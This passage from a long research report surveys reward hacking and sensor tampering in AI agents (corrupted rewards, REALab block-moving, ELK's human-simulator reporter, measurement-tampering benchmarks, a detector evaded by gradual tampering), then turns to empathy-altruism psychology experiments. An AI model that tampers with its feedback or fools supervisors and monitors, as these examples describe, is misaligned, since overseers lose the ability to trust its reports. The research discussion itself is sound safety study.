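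If Cohen and colleagues' argument about the comet defence is right, this limit does not hold. The reward has a maximum, but the probability of keeping it for a million years can always come a little closer to 1, so an agent that cared about that probability would always have a reason to do more.

### Rats, typists and fish

In the spring of 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared bubonic plague and offered a reward for every dead rat. Deliveries grew exponentially, but the rats underground seemed as numerous as ever. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials switched to paying for tails and offered the general public 1 cent each. Residents brought in thousands. People then noticed tailless rats running through the city, perhaps because the catchers had let them go to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their rats, which were now worthless,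 and the rat population surged.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, take the story from a historical account published in 2003. They note that a continuous census of rats wasn't feasible, which is why the officials needed a proxy. Without a census, nobody can say how large the surge was either. The count of tails was presumably accurate, but a tail no longer meant a dead rat. Besides diverting effort from killing rats, the farms produced more of them, a kind of harm that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of scarce resources doesn't include.

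John and colleagues argue that the same mechanism operates in economies, animals and brains. A *regulator*, such as a government or a peahen choosing a mate, rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy for its goal. It needs a proxy because it often can't observe the goal, can't foresee every consequence, and must rank its options on a single scale. Information about the goal can also come too late. Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) gives the example of journals, which must decide whether to accept a finding before they can know if it will hold up.

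According to John and colleagues, two conditions create a pressure that drives proxy and goal apart. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, and there must be ways of producing it that bypass the goal. Nobody has to intend the result:

- In business, the American firm Lincoln Electric paid typists for each keystroke, and some apparently tapped a single key throughout their lunch hour.
- In biology, females of many species prefer red males because the pigment usually goes with good health. Some male fish have evolved other, potentially cheaper, pigments that produce the colour.
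- In the brain, bursts of dopamine help to mark which actions are worth repeating. Addictive drugs cause these bursts directly, so the brain overvalues taking the drug.

John and colleagues call any such divergence "proxy failure", even if the proxy remains useful, whereas this report uses the term only when pursuing the proxy makes the concern worse. They claim that there is a pressure towards divergence, but give reasons why it may not prevail. A company whose internal targets drift too far from profit may go bankrupt, and a female who falls for a false signal may have weaker offspring. Failure should therefore last longest where nothing selects among the regulators, as in some public institutions. They also say that their central hypothesis, that a proxy can diverge from its goal in more ways in more complex systems, still needs rigorous testing.

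One commentator objected that people's everyday rules of thumb also rely on proxies but don't break down through this kind of feedback, perhaps because the regulator and the agent have the same goal. The householder who wants a dry floor relies on the alarm as much as the one who wants silence, but she gains nothing by muting it. The pressure comes from agents who benefit from the proxy and don't share the goal behind it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems likewise assume that something is maximising the proxy, so they don't show that a measure must mislead someone who only consults it.

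### Proxies that nobody can game

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy would be safe however an agent pursued it. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from one *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) to another can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. The proxy is *unhackable* if no switch that raises it lowers the true reward.

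In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. The last line of the table is not in their example.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen daily, and the bedroom with probability 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

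If the owner rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning two other rooms, so this proxy is hackable. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot can't leave a room partly clean, because switching from one set of rooms to another then never raises the proxy score while making the result worse for the owner.

Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in importance also depends on how large they are. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the owner can safely reward cleaning them equally. If the kitchen is worth 3, she can't, because the robot would get more reward for cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone. Roughly, everything a proxy overlooks should together matter no more than any single thing it includes.

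Even the safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. The policy in the last line is worth 1.9 to the owner, but the proxy scores it at 0.9 and ranks it below cleaning the attic alone. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions is constant and so gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't remove this limit. A finite set of policies, by contrast, always has an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor ranks all the policies equally, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently. But it doesn't always have one that simplifies the true ranking by treating some unequal policies as equal and keeping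 the rest of the order.

This result is less damaging to proxies than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict, since a single pair of policies can make a proxy hackable even if no agent would move between them. In the table, a robot that switched from the last policy to cleaning the attic alone would do harm, but one that kept optimising would clean both the attic and the bedroom, which is worth at least 2 to the owner. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a way to solve climate change. They conclude that safety has to come from limiting the available policies or the optimisation, or from methods that don't optimise a reward at all.

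They treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and think the line between tampering and gaming is imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if its effects showed up in the state of the world. That is correct, but a reward calculated from camera images can't penalise what the images no longer show.

### What each remedy requires

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to stop the robot from changing anything that the proxy omits. Neth's planner, starting at (3, 3), would hold beauty at 3 and raise happiness to 3.58, for a total of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. But somebody has to know what the proxy omits and whether any of it has changed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is difficult when the set is large and unknown. In the leaking house, the rule would keep the house from getting wetter while the reading went up,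 but it wouldn't make the house any drier.

#### Changing the proxy

The designer can also replace the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the change in utility per unit of resources used when the attribute rises slightly. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness, so the planner should switch to rewarding beauty. If she always rewards the more sensitive feature and takes small enough steps, she will approach (3.32, 3.32), where the two sensitivities are equal.

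This works only if the robot wastes nothing, so that it gives up an omitted attribute only in exchange for a rewarded one. It must also move slowly enough for people to react, and let them change its objective. If it could be wasteful, it might destroy a great deal of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness. The best worst-case guarantee would then come from switching it off immediately, which gains nothing.

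Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to reach the best state with any number of attributes. The proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others constant. Neth objects that this requires the designer to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters at every point, and that a designer who could do so would have little need for a proxy.

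The objection is even stronger for a removed signal. Nobody values the reading for itself, so it has no sensitivity at all. The designer should therefore reward the dryness of the house instead, but she was using the reading because she couldn't do that.

#### Using several proxies

Using several measures leaves out less than using only one. Suppose Neth's example had a third feature, z, with the constraint 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 20, and each feature started at 2.5, for a total of 7.5. Maximising x alone would end at a total of about 4.17. Maximising x + y would end at about 6.50, which is much better but still below the starting total, because z has fallen to 0. Neth makes the general point that a set of proxies can still miss whatever nobody knows how to measure. The designer can rely on the set only if they know that its omissions are minor.

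Using several measurements can deter tampering if no single act can falsify them all. In the earlier example, the agent that valued silence could repair the leak for 10 or mute the alarm for 1. If the house had eleven alarms and each cost 1 to mute, silencing them all would cost 11, so the agent would call the plumber. But if all eleven were on the same circuit, the agent could switch them off together. The designer therefore has to know that the alarms are independent, even though she doesn't have to know how wet the floor is.

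#### Weakening the incentive

John and colleagues describe a more modest remedy from economists who study pay. The easier it is to distort a measure of performance, the less an employee's pay should depend on it. This helps to explain why so many firms pay fixed wages. The employer needs some idea of how far people can distort the measure, but doesn't have to repair it. However, a weaker incentive also does less to encourage good work. Some firms try to make up for this by giving employees a purpose they can care about, which would change what they want and not only what they are paid for.

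#### Stopping early

Neth's preferred remedy is to build the best proxy available, pursue it until things start to get worse, and then stop and look for a better one. The planner who starts at (3, 3) would stop at about (3.58, 3). She doesn't need to know how valuable each state is, only whether value is rising or falling. Neth thinks this remedy is plausible for public policy, and for AI as long as the system lets people switch it off.

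It can be hard to tell even whether pursuing a proxy is making things better or worse. The damage may come years after the decision that caused it. Things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, while pursuing the proxy is still helping, and stopping then would be a mistake.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, add that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. They rely on mathematical work about the gap between a proxy's score and the true value. If very large gaps are much rarer than very large true values, the highest scores mostly belong to good outcomes, and more optimisation remains useful. If very large gaps are more common, the highest scores mostly belong to outcomes the proxy overrates, and more optimisation becomes useless or harmful. Nobody can tell which case applies without knowing how the gap behaves at extreme scores,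 and that requires a way to measure the true value.

Maier and colleagues infer that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how far developers optimise it. But the mathematical results cover particular families of distributions, including the benign case, and not knowing how the gap behaves is no evidence that it behaves badly. Maier and colleagues are also pessimistic because human preferences are complex and the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that a proxy ignores. But developers who don't know where the turning point is can't tell whether a given limit comes before it.

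Early stopping fails if the only information about the concern comes from the signal the agent is raising. In the house with the adjustable reading, the floor starts to get wetter when y passes 3.58, but the reading keeps improving until the house is as wet as it can be. Someone who watches only the reading will never see a reason to stop. She has to check the floor in a way the agent hasn't interfered with, such as walking across it.

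## Whether an objective can reach past the sensors

A person who doubts a sensor reading can go and check. Hibbard's model-based utility functions would let a machine do something similar, because they score the state of the world it infers rather than the reading. But people have to specify which part of the machine's model the objective refers to, and they can only do that with examples, ratings and corrections, which also reach the machine through an input channel. Dewey and Hibbard show how an agent would behave once it had an objective about the world. Cohen and colleagues doubt that an agent would learn such an objective from a reward signal, because every reward it receives is consistent with the signal itself being the goal.

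### The easy problem and the hard problem

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. In the easy problem, the designers have a utility function they are happy with and can calculate it from what the agent observes. Dewey's observation-utility maximiser solves this. Demski compares the difference between Dewey's agent and a reward maximiser to that between using a word and mentioning it. Dewey's agent pursues the utility function it has now, while the reward maximiser pursues whatever "its utility function" will refer to later.

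In the hard problem, nobody can write the function down, because the designers want the agent to satisfy a particular person and what would satisfy her is in her head. Suppose they give the agent the standard "meet as many of this person's requests as possible". She will make ten requests, and the agent expects to meet six. It could instead persuade her to ask only for easy things and then meet all ten. By the agent's current standard, the first future is worth 6 and the second is worth 10. The present-standard rule gives the agent no reason to hold back, because persuading her changes her requests and leaves the standard as it was.

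The designers could specify the wishes she has today, before the agent has influenced her. This is closer to what they mean, but the agent still has to learn those wishes from evidence it can affect. Dewey's agent weighs several candidate utility functions against what it observes, and Demski thinks it is far from obvious how to set up that uncertainty correctly.

Demski's own example is an AI that tries to do what an idealised human society would decide after long reflection. The AI works out that this society would simulate the real world, including a copy of the AI, and that the copy could take over the society's deliberations. The AI could then make its own values as easy to satisfy as it liked. Demski suggests that the AI should ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of its utility function. This resembles the indifference that lets a user correct an agent in the gridworld.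 He adds that this picture is too neat and probably wrong somewhere.

He likewise divides the delusion box problem into an easy part and a hard part. Having the agent score the world as its model represents it solves the easy part, because the agent then knows that the box shows a false picture. The hard part is keeping the agent away from false pictures that it can't recognise as false, since no agent has a perfect model.

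### Why reward can't reveal its own corruption

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) works out how much an agent can learn from a reward that may be wrong. Its model, called a *corrupt reward decision process*, includes a *corruption function* that turns the true reward of each state into the reward the agent sees. This function does the same job as Everitt and Hutter's delusion function. The agent knows neither the true rewards nor the corruption function. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

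The robot can't tell whether the shower is excellent or the sensor is broken. It could bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes might be the false one. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the truth from the start. They prove that if every true reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, any strategy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

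They don't find this surprising, since without any limit on corruption there is no connection between what the agent sees and what is true. A second result is more troubling. An agent that treats reward purely as evidence about the true reward can still do almost as badly as possible, even when only a few states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and it can reach any state and stay there. It visits every state and settles in the one with the most promising reading, which may be corrupt.

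The agent learns how good a state is only while it is in that state. So if the reading in the shower is too high, the robot cannot discover the error from anything it sees elsewhere.

### Evidence from somewhere else

Now suppose the robot can also learn about the shower from other rooms, perhaps by asking someone in the kitchen. Each room is worth 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one room gives it false information.

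| Where the robot is | Value it observes for the kitchen | Value it observes for the shower |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 |
| Hallway | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows alone show that the kitchen is worth 1, since otherwise both rooms would be giving false information. The rooms give different values for the shower, and the robot can't tell which is right. Either the shower is worth 0 and is the corrupt room, or it is worth 1 and the kitchen is corrupt. Even so, the robot is better off than an ordinary reinforcement learner, which would have seen a 1 in each room and no conflict between them.

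The third row shows that the shower is worth 0. If it were worth 1, the kitchen and the hallway would both be corrupt, but at most one room can be. More generally, Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can eventually learn the true value of any state it can observe from more than 2q states, because the majority will be right. It can also learn the value from a single state that the designers have made safe, such as their own laboratory.

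They call this arrangement *decoupled* reinforcement learning. Stories can provide it because they can describe any situation from anywhere, and a supervisor can provide it by evaluating distant situations while the robot is back in the laboratory. Watching what people do is less reliable, because their choices mostly carry information about states they can reach from where they are. In one example, a person is trying to leave a certain state and succeeds half the time, but the agent always misperceives what she does there, so she seems to be trying to stay. The observations fit equally well with her wanting to stay and being thrown out half the time. The agent considers an accurate sensor more likely than a faulty one, so it concludes that she wants to stay and keeps her there against her wishes.

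Cross-checking depends on the limit q, and the agent can't learn that limit from the evidence. If every room gave false information in the same way, the robot would see perfect agreement. Eleven leak alarms on one circuit have the same weakness. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reports that when an attack on crowd-tracking sensors made the compromised sensors consistent with one another, detectors that looked only for statistical irregularities became much worse at noticing it. The attacker was not a learning agent, but an agent that had to satisfy several sensors would have reason to look for the same kind of attack.

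Where cross-checking isn't possible, Everitt and colleagues suggest *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random among states whose reward is high enough instead of seeking the highest. They tested this in a gridworld with several tiles truly worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that showed 1 but was worth 0. An ordinary learner spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. One quantilising agent observed about the same reward, 0.92, but its true reward was 0.77. It never found out which tile was corrupt, and did well because good tiles outnumbered the corrupt one. Good states may not outnumber corrupt ones for an agent skilled enough to create corrupt states itself.

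### Asking about one action while taking another

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which an agent can physically tamper with its feedback. The reward is represented only by the distance between two blocks on the floor. The agent is supposed to collect apples, but it can also carry a block away. An ordinary reward learner went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples.

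The companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), offers a remedy in which a supervisor rates how good an action would be, taking its later consequences into account. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only about the action it asked about.

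Suppose the supervisor rates collecting an apple at 1 and moving a block at 0, but moving a block adds 10 to the next rating the agent sees. The agent is equally likely to do either.

| | Seen if it collects an apple | Seen if it moves a block | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about collecting an apple | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Asks about moving a block | 0 | 10 | 5 |

An ordinary agent always receives a rating of the action it has just taken, so it compares 1 for the apple with 10 for the block and learns to move blocks. The decoupled agent compares an average of 6 for the apple with 5 for the block and learns to collect apples. The 10 raises both averages equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison, even if the supervisor never notices the tampering.

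The cancellation works only if tampering changes every rating by the same amount. If moving a block added 10 only to ratings of block-moving, the averages would be 1 for the apple and 5 for the block, and the agent would learn to tamper. An assistant that flattered its user into liking flattery would be an example. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption don't meet their condition.

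They tested the method on a task with small apples in one room and a large apple behind a locked door.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from the reward the blocks show | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Learns from ratings of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Learns from ratings of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
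| Receives the true reward directly | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. Decoupling brought tampering down to the same level, but most of the improvement came from using ratings and considering only one step at a time. An agent trained that way had no reason to walk over to the blocks, and tampered only when it happened to be near one. Each figure averages only two training runs.

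The second row shows how a detector can fail. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent it had not seen before, but the agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The supervisor for these agents already had good judgement, because it was a program that had learned the task from the true rewards. Decoupling can keep an agent from corrupting a supervisor's ratings, but it can't make those ratings accurate. If a supervisor rates a plan highly because she can't see that it will hide the leak, the agent will learn that plan even though the rating is uncorrupted.

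### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that runs a vault containing a diamond. The AI can operate many devices to stop thieves, in combinations too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Human supervisors judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. But a video looks equally good whether the diamond is safe or someone has put a picture of it in front of the lens.

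More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend them, but they don't want to depend on always having enough. They hope to use what the predictor has already computed. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief sets up a screen, its calculations must include the screen somewhere. So they add a *reporter*, another part of the system that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

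People can train the reporter only on scenes where they are confident of the answer, including scenes with obvious tampering. This training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and answers from it. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

| Scene | In training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
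|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind an obvious screen | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a screen no person could detect | No | "No" | "Yes" |

Both reporters get every training question right, so the honest one scores no higher in training. If the people labelling the scenes sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces the mistakes. And if the AI then chooses plans based on the human simulator's answers, it again has an incentive to fool people.

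This resembles Cohen's problem of distinguishing the number on the magic box from the number the camera records. Cohen's agent could do this with a piece of paper, but the trainers have no such test because they don't know the right answer in the one kind of scene where the reporters differ.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator anyway, because the predictor already represents what is going on and translating this may be the most natural way to answer. But they look for a method that would guarantee it.

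One idea is to let a person operate the vault, secretly plan the tampering and then label the scene. She knows what she did even when an onlooker would be fooled, so a reporter that imitates the onlooker will make errors. But a reporter that checks for every trick a person might think of would match all her labels and still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody understands.

Early the following year, the Alignment Research Center, whose approach the three had set out, offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes the main types and gives a counterexample to each. One proposal begins with a series of thefts in which the thief raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, then half a second, then a quarter. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator answers "No" all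 ten times. The human simulator answers "No" nine times and then "Yes", although the tenth theft is almost the same as the ninth. The trainers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence hardly changes the predictor's state, but it can mean that the diamond is gone. An honest reporter's answer would have to change abruptly at that point, and the human simulator might well be smoother. The center had not found a definition of smoothness that reliably favours the honest reporter.

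These counterexamples are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one case where it would fail, however unlikely, because they want a method that still works when AI systems far exceed human ability. This is a sensible way to look for a guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how often training would produce a human simulator. A method that fails in an imagined case may still work on every system that people build.

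### Experiments on hidden tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into a test for language models. In one of its four datasets, the vault is a list in a short computer program and the diamond is an object in the list. Some lines of the program act as a protector and others as a robber. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed description of the vault includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector rewrites the shine and description measurements so that they always pass, and the robber then removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard.

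A model first learns to predict the measurements. Researchers then try to turn it into a detector of the diamond itself, using 5,000 trusted examples in which the measurements are always correct and 20,000 others in which they may not be. All three measurements are positive in half of those 20,000, but the diamond is gone in one in five of these cases. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random genuine case above a random fake one. Guessing would score 50%, and so would a detector that had only learned whether all three measurements were positive.

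The researchers' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. A model trained on the true answers in the diamond dataset did the task easily, so it could tell real diamonds from fake ones. The difficulty was getting it to do so without those answers. However, the researchers wrote the tampering into the examples themselves, rather than having an AI discover it while pursuing a goal.

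Two experiments from 2026 are less directly relevant to the vault. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) described the judge to the model during training. The model had to decide whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. It received a reward of 1 for pointing out a wrong answer and s for wrongly agreeing with it, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and a label showed its value. Since s averages about 1, a model without the label gains nothing on average by correcting people. A model with the label can learn that wrongly agreeing earns less reward when the judge is less gullible. After training, Harris and colleagues gave the model a label it had never seen, for a judge who couldn't be swayed at all.

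Models trained this way agreed with 21.6% of incorrect answers, against 47.9% for models trained without the label. The model learned to follow the label in six of nine runs. This is encouraging, because the models behaved better under an unseen judge than the flawed judges used in training had required. But training rewarded the honest answer more whenever s was below 1, whereas in the vault, no training example rewards a reporter for revealing a theft that people can't detect.

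The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered models' text while they were still writing it. All 19 models tested then assigned lower probabilities to the words that followed, but almost none reported that anyone had interfered. Those that mentioned the oddity attributed it to something innocent, such as a typo or a joke. Finding words less probable is much less than knowing that someone has tampered with them, so this is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the vault example needs. Still, it shows that asking a model isn't a dependable way to find out what has registered inside it.

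### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would need an agent that finds its own ways to fake results, and a record of what really happened that is never used in training. Researchers would train a reporter only on cases that people can judge, then question it about the rest and compare its answers with the record. If the reporter identified fakes that careful people missed, across repeated runs and as the agents became more capable, that would be strong evidence that an objective learned through signals can reach past them.

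The opposite conclusion would require two findings. First, a classifier trained on the hidden record would have to recover the truth from the agent's internal calculations, which would show that the information was there. Second, every method that didn't use the record would have to keep producing the answers people would have given. If the classifier also failed, the experiment would be inconclusive, because the agent might have no information that its results were fake. Roger and colleagues' diamond dataset comes closest to this pattern, but their techniques recovered part of the truth without the record, so it doesn't fully support either conclusion.

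Even a clear success would not satisfy Christiano and colleagues, because the hidden record is another measurement that the researchers have to trust. The record can't cover tampering that would also fool the researchers. For that case, they would need an argument that the training method must produce the honest reporter. The proof about corrupted rewards doesn't rule out such an argument. It shows that an agent learns nothing from reward when every kind of corruption is possible, but the designers of a real system usually know something about which of their instruments can fail together.

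## Whether people help others or relieve their own distress

Watching another person suffer is usually unpleasant. The unpleasant feeling signals that something is wrong, and it stops if the onlooker ends the suffering or looks away. According to Russell's theory of desire, she wanted whichever of the two brought her peace. Since 1981, psychologists have tested this idea by making it easy to look away and counting how many people still help.

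Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, classify motives by their ultimate goal, which is what a person pursues for its own sake. A motive is altruistic if that goal is to increase another's welfare, and egoistic if it is to increase one's own. Most people enjoy having helped, but this doesn't make their motive egoistic, because pleasure can follow from reaching a goal without being the goal. Someone can have both kinds of motive at once and can be wrong about which she has.

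A single act rarely reveals a person's ultimate goal. In Batson and Shaw's example, music-loving Suzie is unusually attentive to Frank, a well-off colleague, who wonders if she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she invites John instead. Frank now knows she just wanted to go to the concert, because she lost interest in him once she could go without him. To distinguish sympathy from self-relief in the same way, an experimenter has to let people end their own distress without ending the other person's.

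### Elaine and the electric shocks

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues published the first of these escape experiments in 1981. Forty-four female students each watched a video of a young woman, Elaine, receiving electric shocks during a memory task. The students believed the video was live, but it was a recording and Elaine was acting. She reacted badly to the shocks and explained that as a child she had been thrown from a horse onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked each student if she would take Elaine's place.

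Half the students had agreed to watch only the first two of ten rounds, so they could refuse to help and leave. The others would have to watch the rest if they refused. Each student had read a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests seem either much like the student's own or very different. Batson's team expected students to feel more empathy for someone like themselves.

| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
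|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 18% helped | 64% helped |
| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 91% helped | 82% helped |

If all the students had wanted only to end their own distress, an easy exit should have reduced helping in both rows. It did so only when Elaine seemed different. Leaving would not stop the shocks, so a student who wanted them to stop had no reason to prefer it to helping. But each cell contained only eleven students, and the 18% is two students.

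A second experiment used a placebo to change how students interpreted their feelings. The experimenters told some students that the pill would cause warmth and sensitivity, and others that it would cause uneasiness. Students who expected warmth could attribute their sympathy to the pill, so their reaction to Elaine seemed to be distress. Those who expected uneasiness could attribute their distress to the pill, so their reaction seemed to be sympathy. When students could leave, 33% of the distress group and 83% of the sympathy group helped. When they had to keep watching, 75% of the distress group and 58% of the sympathy group helped.

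More than half a dozen experiments had used the escape design by 1991. According to Batson and Shaw, an easy exit consistently reduced helping among people who felt mainly *personal distress*, such as anxiety or upset, but not among people who felt mainly *empathy*, meaning sympathy, compassion and tenderness. Empathy in this sense is often unpleasant too, so the people who stayed also had a bad feeling they could have escaped.

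### Knowing without seeing

A student who leaves stops seeing Elaine but still knows she is getting shocks. The students who felt the most empathy might have expected that knowledge to trouble them, and helped in order to avoid that distress. If so, leaving was an easy escape only for students who felt little empathy.

Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tested this possibility in 2009. They told some participants that a memory procedure would soon erase their memory of what they had just heard about a person in need, and told others that it would strengthen that memory. Participants with little empathy helped less if they expected to forget. Those with more empathy helped whether or not they expected to forget, although forgetting would have ended their worry, just as the pill would have ended the mother's. The test works only if participants believed the procedure could erase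 the memory.

Guilt can also last after the victim is out of sight. In one experiment that Batson and Shaw describe, people could volunteer to take shocks in someone's place, but first had to pass a qualifying test. Some were told that most students pass it, and others that most fail. Those who thought the test was hard could volunteer, make little effort, and fail without having a reason to feel guilty. People with low empathy did worse when they were told most students fail, while people with high empathy did better, as one would expect if they wanted to stop the other person's shocks.

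Fear of disapproval might also explain the results. Archer and Gollwitzer (1981) argued that the existing account of empathy and helping left out other factors, and Batson and Shaw cite them for the idea that empathic people help only when they expect others to judge them. In two later experiments, some participants could refuse to help without anyone finding out, and those who felt more empathy still helped more.

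Perhaps empathic people want to hear good news. A person who sends money to a stranger may look forward to the stranger's relief, much as the mother in the earlier example looks forward to a telegram. Batson and colleagues tested this in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). In two of the experiments, participants heard an interview with someone in need and then chose to hear from the same person or someone else. Before choosing, they learned that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance that the first person's situation had improved.

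Someone who wanted only good news should be more interested in an update on the person when good news is more likely. Participants with high empathy chose the update more often than others, and their interest didn't rise steadily with the odds of good news. Batson and Shaw report weak evidence of such a rise among participants with low empathy. So people who had begun to care wanted to know how the person was doing, even if the news would probably be bad.

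### Repairing one's own mood

Robert Cialdini and his colleagues offered a different egoistic explanation in 1987. They proposed that empathy for a sufferer makes people sad, and that people help to cheer themselves up because most adults have learned to find helping rewarding. Walking away from Elaine wouldn't cheer them up, since they could leave the room and still be sad. The explanation therefore fits the escape experiments, but it also implies that anything else that lifted their mood should replace helping.

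Cialdini's group tested whether empathic people help in order to relieve their own sadness. In one experiment, some participants who had felt empathy received money or praise before they had a chance to help, and they helped less. In another, participants took a placebo that they were told would keep their mood from changing for a while, so they would not expect helping to improve it. Again, empathic participants helped less. Batson and Shaw object that these procedures also distracted people. An unexpected payment may make people stop thinking about the victim, which would reduce their empathy as well as their sadness.

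A cleaner test promises people a pleasant experience whether or not they help. Mark Schaller and Cialdini did this in 1988 and claimed support for their mood-repair explanation, but they admitted that the evidence was weak. The amount of help people offered fitted mood repair better than altruism, but the difference was statistically reliable only in an unplanned analysis that accounted for the time of the semester. The proportion of people who helped fitted altruism at least as well as mood repair. In two similar experiments that Batson's group published in 1989, the promise of a better mood did not remove the effect of empathy on helping. In 1988, David Schroeder and colleagues had independently failed to find support for mood repair.

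John Dovidio, Judith Allen and Schroeder used a more specific test in 1990. They led participants to feel empathy about one of a young woman's two problems, then offered them a chance to help with that problem or the other. Helping with either should improve a helper's mood. Empathy increased helping only with the problem that had aroused it, which is hard to explain if people helped only to improve their mood.

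Cialdini later accepted much of this. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues say that Batson's hypothesis appears to have "won the war in important respects" against the earlier egoistic accounts. They still criticise the practice of ruling out one selfish motive at a time, each in a different situation. Guilt might explain helping in one experiment and sadness in another, so ruling out guilt in the second would not show that people helped unselfishly.

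Their new explanation was *oneness*, the sense that another person is partly oneself. They asked 90 students to imagine that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative had just been evicted, and to say how much help they would offer, from nothing to a rent-free home. The students also rated their empathy, distress and sadness. Two further questions measured oneness by having the students choose from pairs of increasingly overlapping circles and rate how well the word "we" described the relationship.

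Empathy still predicted offers of help after the researchers controlled for distress and sadness, but not after they also controlled for oneness. Oneness alone explained 30% of the variation in help, and empathy alone explained less than 1%. Two more studies, one about orphaned children and one covering three kinds of need, produced the same pattern.

These studies recorded what people said they would do for someone they were imagining. They also varied the closeness of the relationship, and people may offer a sibling a room out of duty or habit, however much self-other overlap they report. *Digital Altruists*, a large preregistered experiment from 2018 in which the person in need was a stranger, had a different result. William McAuliffe and his colleagues found that empathic concern predicted the quality of the support people wrote to the stranger, while self-oriented emotions and self-other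 overlap did not account for it. Asking people to imagine the stranger's feelings, which is part of the standard method, didn't clearly increase empathy compared with giving no instructions, but asking them to stay objective reduced it.

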